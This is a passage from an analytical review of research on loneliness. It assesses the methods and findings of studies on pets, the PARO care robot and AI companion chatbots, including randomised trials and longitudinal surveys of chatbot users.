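
The table lists the trials from most to least precise. The last column is a rough check on the review's figures, calculated from the average scores the review gives for each group. It is the intervention group's change minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation at the start.

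| What the trial tested | People | Standard error | Effect in the review | Effect from average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help website for adults with depressive symptoms | 95 | 0.21 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Online support group for chronically ill rural women | 100 | 0.21 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Online self-care programme for high school students | 108 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Therapy chatbot for young adults | 81 | 0.23 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
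| Video calls for nursing home residents | 80 | 0.23 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Guided group sessions on Zoom for older adults | 82 | 0.28 | −0.82 | −0.46 |
| PARO for care home residents in Auckland | 34 | 0.37 | −1.05 | −0.67 |

In the review's figures, five of the seven trials have effects almost exactly at zero and the two least precise have large effects, which is why the Egger test was significant. Trim-and-fill nevertheless finds no asymmetry. It ranks the trials from 1 to 7 by their distance from the average. The ranks add up to 28, so each side of a balanced funnel would have about 14. The two outlying trials hold ranks 6 and 7, which add up to 13, close to the 14 expected.

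Even a clearly lopsided funnel plot wouldn't prove that trials went unpublished, because small trials can also have larger effects when their interventions differ. The two outlying trials both offered live group sessions led by a person, while the others relied on self-help material, a chatbot, video calls or a support group that didn't meet live. Kim and Jeon interpret the Egger test only when there are at least ten trials, because it has little power with fewer, and none of their seven outcomes had that many. With seven trials, a significant test and a result of "none missing" are both weak evidence about whether any trials went unpublished.

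Yeh, Lei and colleagues (2019) pooled six studies of pets and death from any cause in *A modest protective association between pet ownership and cardiovascular diseases*. Their Egger test was also significant (p = 0.01), and they warned of possible publication bias. But owners and non-owners had nearly identical odds of dying (an odds ratio of 1.01), so there was no apparent benefit for publication bias to explain.

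The gap between the last two columns of the table is a bigger worry for the Olomouc review than missing trials. In the high school trial, loneliness fell by 8.5 points with the self-care programme and by 1.0 point without it, yet the review gives an effect of exactly zero. The review standardised the scores somewhat differently, taking account of the correlation between each person's scores before and after, but it is hard to see how that could reduce the effect to zero. On the rough figures, all seven trials favour the intervention, the unweighted average is about −0.36, and the Egger test is far from significant. The review may therefore have understated the benefit, and its sign of publication bias may come from how it calculated the effects.

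The rough figures should also be treated with caution. In the Auckland trial, the PARO group started 4.7 points lonelier than the control group and finished 1.7 points less lonely. Some of that change may have happened because high scores tend to move back towards the average.

The reviewers also made no separate search for unpublished work. They excluded eight trials that did not report enough statistics, and they did not ask the researchers for the missing numbers. We would learn more from those numbers than from any test based on a funnel plot.

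### Other sources of distortion

People who love animals are more likely to volunteer for studies of animals. Mokos and colleagues avoided this bias by using a survey whose invitation didn't mention pets. Among respondents whose households later lost a dog, 36% had said that the dog was not important to them. Few such people would respond to a call for devoted owners. Researchers may also be attached to animals. Bauman and colleagues declared their ownership of five dogs between them as a conflict of interest, although their analysis did not favor dog ownership.

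Researchers can't hide from residents or staff who has a robot. Kim and Jeon identify this as the most consistent problem in the 34 care robot studies they reviewed. People who know who got the robot may rate that person more favorably, though this doesn't always happen. In the large Australian trial, staff knew which homes had PARO, but their ratings of agitation still showed no clear benefit.

Weak control conditions can make the benefits of animals look larger than they are. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of animal visits in medical settings that found significantly smaller effects in studies where the control group also got human company. This fits the robot trials, where a visiting researcher or caregiver may have supplied much of the benefit.

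Researchers who measure many outcomes can emphasise whichever gave the best result. In the 1995 heart study, dogs gave a clearer result than pets in general, and in the Auckland study, loneliness was a secondary outcome that showed a better result than the main one. Researchers often have a very wide choice of measures. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies of animal-assisted therapy for autistic children in which no two studies used the same standardised measure. Selective reporting is less of a concern in newer robot trials. Kim and Jeon rated all 34 studies in their review, published from 2015 onwards, at low risk of it.

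A trial that produces several papers can also look like several trials, as the Australian PARO trial did in Kim and Jeon's review. Publishing this way is normal and often useful. For example, one of three papers from a Norwegian PARO trial found no overall benefit for quality of life (p = 0.12) but a significant benefit for residents with severe dementia (p = 0.008).

Pet food companies have paid for some of the research on pets. *Service dogs for autistic children and family system functioning* lists Nestlé Purina among its funders. Staff of the WALTHAM Centre for Pet Nutrition, which belongs to the pet food company Mars, helped to write *Evolution of research into the mutual benefits of human animal interaction* (2014). *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)* cites evidence that veterinary trials with drug company funding or involvement report positive findings more often,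 but those trials tested medicines for animals and don't show that pet food money biases studies of loneliness. Two papers with Waltham involvement reached unfavorable conclusions. The 2014 overview reports that researchers had made limited progress in the 20 years after a 1987 meeting called for better studies, and the pandemic survey that Waltham supported found no link between pets and loneliness.

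Among the robot studies, the clearest case of sponsor involvement is the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo. A company that helped provide the service also paid for the trial and handled the questionnaires. Independent staff could have collected the answers even if the company paid for the trial.

### The same problems in research on AI companions

Research on AI companions has already reduced the problem of small samples. With the 981 people in the four-week ChatGPT experiment split into two equal groups, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations would be significant, compared with 0.64 in trials with 20 people per group. If the true effect were 0.1, the significant benefits found in trials of the larger size would average about 0.17, which is still too high but much closer to the true effect than the average of 0.77 in the smaller trials.

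Larger samples don't make the groups comparable, though. In the population studies that Bauman and colleagues pooled, about nine in ten participants came from one Swedish study of dogs and survival, which had over 3.4 million. That study gave a very precise estimate but did not adjust for smoking or exercise. Data from millions of chatbot conversations would have the same weakness, because people choose whether to use a chatbot, for how long and when to quit.

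Preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned outcomes and analysis before they collect data, makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards. It also leaves a record of trials that never appear in a journal. Registering a trial afterwards, as the Auckland researchers did, doesn't give readers this protection. A chatbot experiment that runs online for a few weeks is much easier to plan and register in full than a study of people who happen to get a dog. Preregistration can't help with choices a company makes before researchers see any data, such as which records to release.

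Access to data may be a more serious problem for research on AI companions than for research on pets. Anyone can recruit and question dog owners, but only OpenAI can examine how people use ChatGPT across its whole service, and it decides what to publish. Even if OpenAI hides nothing, an outside team that gets a different result from a smaller sample may have no way to find out why.

AI companions also change faster than researchers can study them. Researchers can still repeat the 1980 heart study with dog owners because dogs have changed little since then, but a company may have replaced a chatbot's model, changed its personality or withdrawn it within two years of a trial. If a repeat trial gives a different result, the original finding may have been a fluke, or it may have been true of the earlier version. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping a fixed copy of the model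 and testing it again alongside the new one. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and store, and much harder with commercial apps.

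## Whether comfort from a chatbot lasts

Studies found that dogs and the robot seal PARO gave comfort in the moment but had little lasting benefit. If AI companions have similar effects, talking to one should lift a person's mood for a while but leave them, after a few weeks, about as lonely as they would have been anyway. Several randomised trials of conversational AI are now large enough to test this prediction.

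The prediction could be wrong in either direction. A chatbot can discuss a bad day at work, so its comfort, unlike a dog's, might build up into lasting relief. But a chatbot might also take up evenings people would otherwise spend with friends, and leave them lonelier.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured momentary comfort by asking people how lonely they felt just before and just after a short session. They used three questions from the UCLA loneliness scale, worded for the present moment and scored from 0 to 100. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Some chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot running on a version of GPT-3. Others chatted with Jessie believing it was a person, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube,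 or did nothing.

| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

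The chatbot eased loneliness about as much as a stranger did. But with around 50 people in each group, the true difference between the two could be 6 or 7 points either way, which is as large as the drop in loneliness. Loneliness also fell after both the chatbot and YouTube, though only the chatbot's effect was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that the 3.7-point gap between those two falls could be due to chance.

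The clearest contrast is with participants who did nothing for 15 minutes, which is an unusual way to spend time. They were told to avoid devices, people and even pets, which left them alone with their thoughts. It isn't surprising that they got lonelier, and any pastime would look good by comparison.

About half of the recruits had also failed a comprehension check, apparently because one question was confusing. The researchers had excluded these people, but the results held up when they were included.

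Later experiments were larger and had better comparisons. In May 2024 the team gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. One, Jessie, was told to be caring and friendly. Another was a businesslike assistant that gave no emotional responses, and the last could only convert units, do arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited chatbot. The difference between Jessie and the limited chatbot was 0.5 standard deviations, a medium effect.

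People who talked to Jessie also felt much more "heard", averaging 71 out of 100 on questions such as whether the chatbot had put itself in their shoes, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard explained more of Jessie's advantage than how competently it conversed. But participants rated the chatbot at about the same time as they rated their loneliness, so people who had already cheered up may have rated it more generously. The evidence that the instructions matter is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots that used the same underlying model.

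Asking people before a session how lonely they are might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards. To check this, the team ran another experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only at the end. Average loneliness was 25.6 among Jessie's users and 36.9 among users of the limited chatbot.

The Journal of Consumer Research version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) also tests whether people feel better just because they have disclosed something personal or been distracted. Sasin's business school summary, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reports that chatting reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves disclosure, and more than YouTube, which provides distraction. It also reports that the loneliest people gained the most, though some of that gain may be because extreme scores tend to move towards the average.

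These experiments confirm the first part of the prediction. Fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot makes people feel less lonely, and the effect is larger than PARO's later effects on pleasure, although the studies measured very different outcomes in very different people.

### A week of daily sessions

To test whether the relief builds up, De Freitas and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment in April 2024. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day. By then Jessie ran on GPT-4 and could bring up details from earlier conversations. A comparison group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The main analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days.

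Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session with the chatbot Jessie, from 36.6 to 30.7, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. PARO's effect on pleasure also peaked early, but it kept shrinking over ten weeks. The Jessie experiment lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether the chatbot's effect would have kept shrinking too.

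The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next conversation. In the researchers' model, the comparison group averaged roughly 36 points for loneliness, about 5 more than the chatbot users averaged after a session. The chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their sessions. So people who talked to Jessie every day generally started the next conversation about as lonely as people who had never talked to it.

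Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups. The comparison group only answered questions, yet its loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, or more than 8 points by the last day. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Without a comparison group, it would have been easy to credit the chatbot with the whole decline.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), probably because a chatbot session took about 20 minutes and the comparison survey took less than two. Those who left may have been the people who found the conversations tedious. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts and, separately, when they compared demographically matched groups.

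According to the experiment's 2024 abstract, an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the 2026 abstract, this became the more careful claim that a companion "consistently provides momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily comfort adds up over two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have moved away from old friends and haven't yet made new ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student a daily task. Some chatted on the messaging app Discord with Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Some texted another first-year student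 chosen at random, and the others wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

All the students took the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. A student who started with a score of 40 would drop 3.6 points after texting a person and 0.8 points after using the chatbot or journal.

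Students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood afterward than students who journaled, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journaling group. Li told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard."

A lack of warmth or use doesn't seem to explain why Sam had no effect on loneliness. Students in both chat groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, and Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can support someone else, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to do this.

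Surveys don't find dog owners clearly less lonely than other people, so caring for another creature can't be enough by itself to relieve loneliness. Perhaps it matters that the other party can understand the support and be grateful for it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students in the human group swapped contact details at the end, and notes that a fellow student can invite you to a study group or a campus event.

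Petrova also describes an important weakness in the trial. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, so they knew what their partner looked like and had some reason to trust them. Students in the chatbot group had no such meeting. Part of the advantage of texting a stranger may therefore come from that meeting.

This objection doesn't affect the comparison between Sam and the journal, since neither involved meeting anyone. That is the comparison that tests the prediction from pets, and the chatbot did no better than writing a sentence a day in the journal.

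Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, which might have left the chatbot little to improve, although the students who texted each other started from a similar level and did improve. The size of the trial is a greater concern. If the groups had about 100 students each, the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm from the chatbot.

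*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), another randomised trial, similarly found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. However, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

### Twenty-eight days of personal conversations

The largest of these trials found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. At the end, the group asked to talk to AI was lonelier, less satisfied with life and reported more depressive feelings than the control group.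 They also ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time with friends and family in person.

The same people generally found the conversations pleasant. Pleasant conversations and rising loneliness can go together, just as someone can enjoy every cigarette.

The researchers preregistered the trial in January 2026. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out opposing hypotheses. Talking to AI might help people put their worries into words and cope with them, or it might encourage them to keep going over their problems. It might strengthen their relationships, or it might replace some of their time with other people. The results fit the pessimistic hypotheses, but because the plan allowed for either outcome, the preregistration doesn't show that the researchers had the right explanation.

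The abstract gives the direction of the harm but not its size, which matters as much. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to complete the study, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. With 12,365 people, a difference as small as about 0.04 would be statistically significant. The trial's three-question loneliness scale runs from 3 to 9. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, an effect of 0.06 would be about a tenth of a point, the same as if one person in ten changed one answer from "hardly ever" to "some of the time" and no one else changed. An effect of this size would matter little to most users, but it could matter across a country. To explain the harm, Fréget told Osmonbekov he imagined that some conversations leave a person "slightly less inclined to go out".

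The true effect of having the conversations may be larger than the average difference between the groups, because the planned analysis compares everyone randomly assigned to each group, whether or not they followed the instructions. If only half of the AI group talked to a chatbot more than they otherwise would have, the effect on those people would be about twice the average difference. The control group kept its usual AI use, according to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), so some people in it also talked to AI about personal matters.

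The researchers never saw the conversations. Participants counted the days they had talked to the chatbot and reported the total at the end. The main comparison doesn't depend on these totals, but they are a poor guide to how many conversations it takes to cause harm, because people misremember and may want to look as if they had followed instructions.

Participants also chose their own tool, such as ChatGPT or the French company Mistral's Le Chat. This makes the trial more like everyday life than the experiments with Jessie or Sam, but its result averages many products. A companion designed to make people feel heard could have helped while other tools did harm, and the average wouldn't show it.

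The lack of an active control is a bigger weakness. The AI group had to spend part of every day on their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, while the control group had no such task. Writing about worries for 28 days might lower a person's mood even in a paper diary. A third group that wrote about the same topics without AI would show whether the harm came from the chatbot or from focusing on problems every day. People in the AI group also knew what the researchers were studying, which may have led some to think of themselves as lonely.

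The extra dinners eaten alone are harder to explain by mood or wording. Participants reported them from memory, but counting last week's dinners is easier than judging how isolated one feels. People who feel low may stay home, though, so this result doesn't prove that time with the chatbot directly replaced time with friends.

### Two weeks without AI

Another kind of test takes AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

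Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who went two weeks without AI. They also had more in-person contact and felt more supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. General wellbeing and emotional state didn't clearly change.

Most of these people did not have an ongoing personal relationship with an AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the ban they had asked family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. The trial therefore suggests that AI can reduce contact between people even when it offers no companionship, because asking for help is one way people keep in touch.

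The matching results are weaker evidence than they seem. About 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the researchers had to assume that the missing answers followed a predictable pattern. People in the two-week group also knew they were giving something up and received $80 if they managed it, while the others received less than $6. Those in the two-week group may have felt proud of themselves or noticed their social lives more. The effects were small, so modest biases like these could account for much of them.

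### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Contact with AI | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Lower just afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 15 minutes a day | Daily questions only | Lower after each session, with no build-up |
| Li and colleagues | Daily chats for two weeks | A one-sentence journal or a fellow student | Same as with the journal, higher than with a student |
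| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations for 28 days | Usual life | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | None for two weeks | None for one day | Lower without AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked minutes after a conversation, while Li and colleagues asked at the end of two weeks and Fréget and colleagues at the end of four, so only the longer trials measured whether the comfort lasted. The students who talked to Sam also felt better straight after chatting, so the results agree where the trials measured the same thing.

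The control conditions differ too. A chatbot does better than 15 minutes of sitting alone, about as well as writing a sentence in a journal, and worse than usual life, which includes whatever the person would otherwise have done with the time. If a conversation with AI replaces a phone call to a friend, a trial can detect that loss only if its control group is free to make the call.

Li and colleagues' finding of no effect may not conflict with the harm found in France. A trial with about 100 people in each group would almost never detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The chatbot could have made the students very slightly lonelier than journaling did without the trial detecting it.

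The studies also sampled different people. De Freitas and colleagues studied paid online participants with an average age of about 40, Li and colleagues studied students surrounded by potential friends, and Fréget and colleagues studied a broad sample of French adults. Someone who misses dinner with other people to talk to a chatbot loses more than someone who would have eaten alone. Dunn told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. That is encouraging, but in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness also fell among people who only answered questions.

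The topic of conversation may matter most. Jessie's users could discuss anything with a cheerful partner, while the French participants were told to discuss personal matters every day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which about 43% of conversations were for emotional support when participants had to discuss personal topics, compared with about 10% when they could talk about anything. The paper concludes that such support is better only for people who choose it. If that is right, the French trial may overstate the harm to people who turn to AI by choice. It may also understate the harm to the heaviest users, who talk for hours and would be rare in a general sample.

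### How well the animals predicted this

Talking to a friendly chatbot relieved loneliness for a while each day, but the relief didn't accumulate. After two weeks, students who used a supportive chatbot were no less lonely than students who kept a journal. A reader could have forecast these results from the pet surveys and the PARO trials alone, but for the wrong reasons. Chatbots seem to comfort people largely by making them feel heard, while PARO, a robot seal, gives them something to hold and look at.

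The prediction was less accurate about harm. Nothing in the robot trials suggested that a companion would make people lonelier or lead them to eat alone more often. In Tokyo, the talking robot BOCCO emo did not change people's contact with others. Dogs sometimes keep their owners at home, and there were hints in the Hungarian panel that new dog owners became less cheerful, but dogs also get their owners out of the house and talking to strangers. A chatbot has no comparable way of introducing its users to other people.

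Still, part of the contrast may come from the size of the studies. The best survey of pet owners could not rule out a difference in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, and the robot trials were much less precise. If dogs made their owners lonelier by 0.06 standard deviations, nobody would have noticed. A trial as large as the French one that randomly gave people dogs would be a much stronger test of whether chatbots are worse than pets. Without such a trial, the extra dinners eaten alone are the best reason to think that chatbots do harm that pets don't. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long survey, also linked more social chatbot use to greater loneliness later.

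## Attachment to a companion and substitution for people

People may worry about a friend's devotion to her dog or her chatbot because of the bond itself or because it has replaced people in her life. Attachment and substitution can occur separately. A woman may adore her dog and still see friends four evenings a week, while her colleague feels little for ChatGPT but has stopped phoning his brother for advice because the chatbot answers faster. On one reading of the pet research, attachment does no harm unless the pet takes the place of people. If that is also true of AI companions, someone could be very fond of a chatbot without cause for concern.

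### Attachment to pets and mental health

Northrope and colleagues reviewed 116 studies from 1983 to 2024 that measured both people's attachment to their pets and their mental health or wellbeing. Most measured how strong the bond was, and their results conflicted on how that strength relates to mental health or wellbeing.

| What a stronger bond went with | Studies |
|---|---|
| Better mental health | 15 |
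| Better on some measures, no link on others | 10 |
| No link | 33 |
| Better on some measures, worse on others | 2 |
| Worse on some measures, no link on others | 22 |
| Worse mental health | 22 |

The review's figures are slightly inconsistent. It counts 36 mixed studies but describes the results of only 34, and it gives the number that found no link as 33 in two places and 36 in another. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern much. A stronger bond was linked to worse mental health on at least one measure in 44 studies and to better mental health in 25, leaving out the two studies that found both.

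The results depended on what the researchers measured. Of the 25 favourable studies, 17 measured wellbeing, quality of life or happiness. Studies of symptoms, such as depression and anxiety, more often had unfavourable results. These findings are compatible, because an owner can enjoy her dog and still be depressed. One of the two studies with results in both directions found that more attached owners had more positive emotions but were also more depressed, anxious and lonely.

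No study found that children with a stronger bond to their pet had worse mental health, but from university age onwards, people with a stronger bond usually did. If strong bonds were harmful in themselves, they would probably harm children too. Perhaps most children who love their pet also live with a family, while adults who are unusually attached to a pet are more likely to lack company.

Of 14 studies that measured attachment style, 11 found worse mental health among owners who were anxiously attached to their pets, meaning they worried that the animal would not be there for them. Only five found the same for owners who kept their distance from their pets. Anxious attachment therefore looks like a better warning sign than strong attachment, but it may mostly reflect a general tendency to worry, since people who score high on neuroticism or feel insecure with other people also tend to be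 anxious about their pets. In *Human–pet interaction and well-being in mid-to-later adulthood* (2025), spending more time with a pet was associated with higher wellbeing among owners low in anxious attachment and possibly with lower wellbeing among those high in it, but that difference was only marginally significant.

Nearly all of the 116 studies questioned each person once. The two that followed people over time found no link between attachment and mental health.

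### Dogs in place of people

*The Impact of Psychosocial Factors on the Human—Pet Bond* (Azkona, 2025) scored the "person substitution" part of the Lexington scale separately for 189 dog owners and 109 cat owners in Spain. Dog owners with higher substitution scores were lonelier, had less support from other people and had lower mental wellbeing. These links were weaker for the total attachment score. In a model that included all these factors along with age, gender and other differences, low support still predicted a high substitution score, but loneliness and wellbeing did not. None of the links appeared among cat owners.

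Azkona calls the correlations with substitution moderate, which in the paper means between 0.20 and 0.29. With a correlation of 0.25, about 58 of every 100 owners with above-average substitution scores would be lonelier than the typical owner, compared with 42 of every 100 with below-average scores. That is a real difference, but substitution scores would be a poor way to identify individual owners who are in trouble.

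An owner can also agree with the subscale's items without having replaced anyone with a dog. Among the dog owners, the number of people in their close circle explained only about 3% of the variation in substitution scores, and owners who lived alone scored no higher than others. The subscale is better for identifying people who feel short of support than people who have replaced human company with a dog.

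Only 15 of Azkona's 298 participants were very lonely. Owners passed the survey on to other owners, which favours people with friends. The difference between dog and cat owners may also be smaller than it looks. If the correlation for cat owners were really 0.23, a sample of 109 would fail to detect it about one time in three.

*The Link between the Nature of the Human–Companion Animal Relationship and Well-Being* models loneliness as an intermediate step between attachment to a pet and mental wellbeing. Loneliness accounted for at least part of the link for every measure of wellbeing. The models can't show whether attachment or loneliness came first, and owners who were already lonely may have become more attached to their pets.

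### Three ways to explain the link

Suppose a survey finds that people who are strongly bonded to a companion are lonelier than others. Lonely people may bond more strongly because they need the company. Or the bond may isolate people, because evenings with the companion replace evenings with friends. Or something else, such as depression or a fear of rejection, may make people both lonelier and more attached. A single survey would give the same result in all three cases, but other kinds of study would give different results.

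| Explanation | Following people over time | Randomly deciding who gets a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness strengthens the bond | People become lonelier first and more attached later | Contact with people doesn't change |
| The bond isolates people | People become attached first and see fewer people later | People given a companion see fewer people |
| Something else causes both | The link disappears after adjustment for the shared cause | Contact with people doesn't change |

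Two studies in Northrope and colleagues' review found that the link between attachment to dogs and mental health was no longer significant after accounting for how secure owners felt with other people, which suggests that human relationships explain much of the link. Other studies found that support from people predicted mental health better than attachment to a pet did.

Pikhartova, Bowling and Victor (2014), in *Does owning a pet protect older people against loneliness?*, asked whether older people in England got pets because they were lonely or were less lonely because they had pets. Kretzler and colleagues report that people in this nine-year study who had a pet at the start had 31% higher odds of being lonely in the last wave. This counts against the idea that pets protect people from loneliness, but lonely people may already have been more likely to own pets when the study began.

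There is less evidence that pets isolate people. Some owners turn down invitations for the sake of a dog, but *Social and biological pathways linking relationships with companion animals to human well-being* found that owners who spent more time caring for their pets, or were more closely attached to them, had more contact with family and with people outside it. This social contact was in turn associated with higher wellbeing. Spending more time in physical contact with a pet had no such link. For these owners, the pet seems to have been an addition to human company.

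### Character.AI users at one moment

*The Rise of AI Companions*, a Stanford-led study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. In the paper's latest version, 237 of them also shared their chat logs. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

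People who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower on wellbeing than other users with equally intense use, on a scale where typical scores fell between four and five. The pattern also appeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions or their chat logs. However, more intense use went with higher wellbeing. The intensity questionnaire covers more than hours of use, including how far the chatbot is part of someone's daily life and whether they take pride in it. Intensity in this sense is closer to attachment than to substitution, so at first sight the study supports the idea that using a chatbot for company is harmful but a strong bond with it is not.

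However, using a chatbot for companionship doesn't necessarily mean replacing people with it. Someone can enjoy a character's company after dinner with friends. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, as the researchers acknowledge. They also found that self-reported intensity was associated with higher wellbeing, but this association disappeared in their model based on chat logs.

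The abstract of the study's 2025 draft reported a stronger link between companionship use and low wellbeing among people without strong human support, but the later version found no evidence of this. It estimates that the link differs by 0.07 points for each standard deviation of network size, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28. It also reports a test meant to show that any difference is negligible, meaning below 0.10, but this is hard to reconcile with an interval that reaches 0.28. Companionship use may be worse for isolated people or about the same for everyone.

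Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing. In the study's own model, these people had much lower wellbeing than others, but the intense users among them were better off than the light users. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensely went with 0.25 points more wellbeing for someone with an average network, 0.36 points more for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and only 0.14 points more for someone with a larger network. The researchers interpret this as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of friendship. The result fits equally well with chatbots partly making up for missing friends, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

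### The same platform a year later

Much the same team tested substitution more directly in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later, this time also asking how much time they spent with others in person. In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, even after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier. This time, intense use went with lower wellbeing, the reverse of the earlier result. Adjusting for earlier wellbeing makes the newer result more convincing, since cheerful people may give favorable answers about everything, including their chatbots.

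Users who were one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two implies that users who were one standard deviation more intense had about 0.025 standard deviations lower wellbeing because they spent less time with people, which is an eighth of what usually counts as a small effect.

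According to the abstract, engaged users had lower wellbeing mainly because they had less in-person contact. But on the study's estimates, contact accounts for only about 30% of the association between intense use and lower wellbeing. After the researchers adjusted for contact, intense use was still associated with wellbeing 0.06 standard deviations lower. They treat this remainder as unimportant because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it was zero.

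The researchers also asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots reduced it or whether people with less of it turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return for that survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment site, and those who did return had been less happy and used chatbots less intensely at the start. The researchers corrected for this as far as their measurements allowed.

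The study is better evidence on how companionship develops. Among the 331 people who returned and still used chatbots, 173 described chatbots as having a companionship role at the start and 217 did a year later. People who used chatbots intensely at the start were more likely to use them for company later, even after adjustment for how much they already did so. If some users become attached without planning to, asking people why they signed up won't identify everyone at risk.

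### Which comes first

A panel study that asks people about both loneliness and chatbot use several times can show which tends to change first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this over 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, and 979 people answered every time. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

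People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots socially more often four months later, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months after that. This suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbots then make it slightly worse. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not become less connected.

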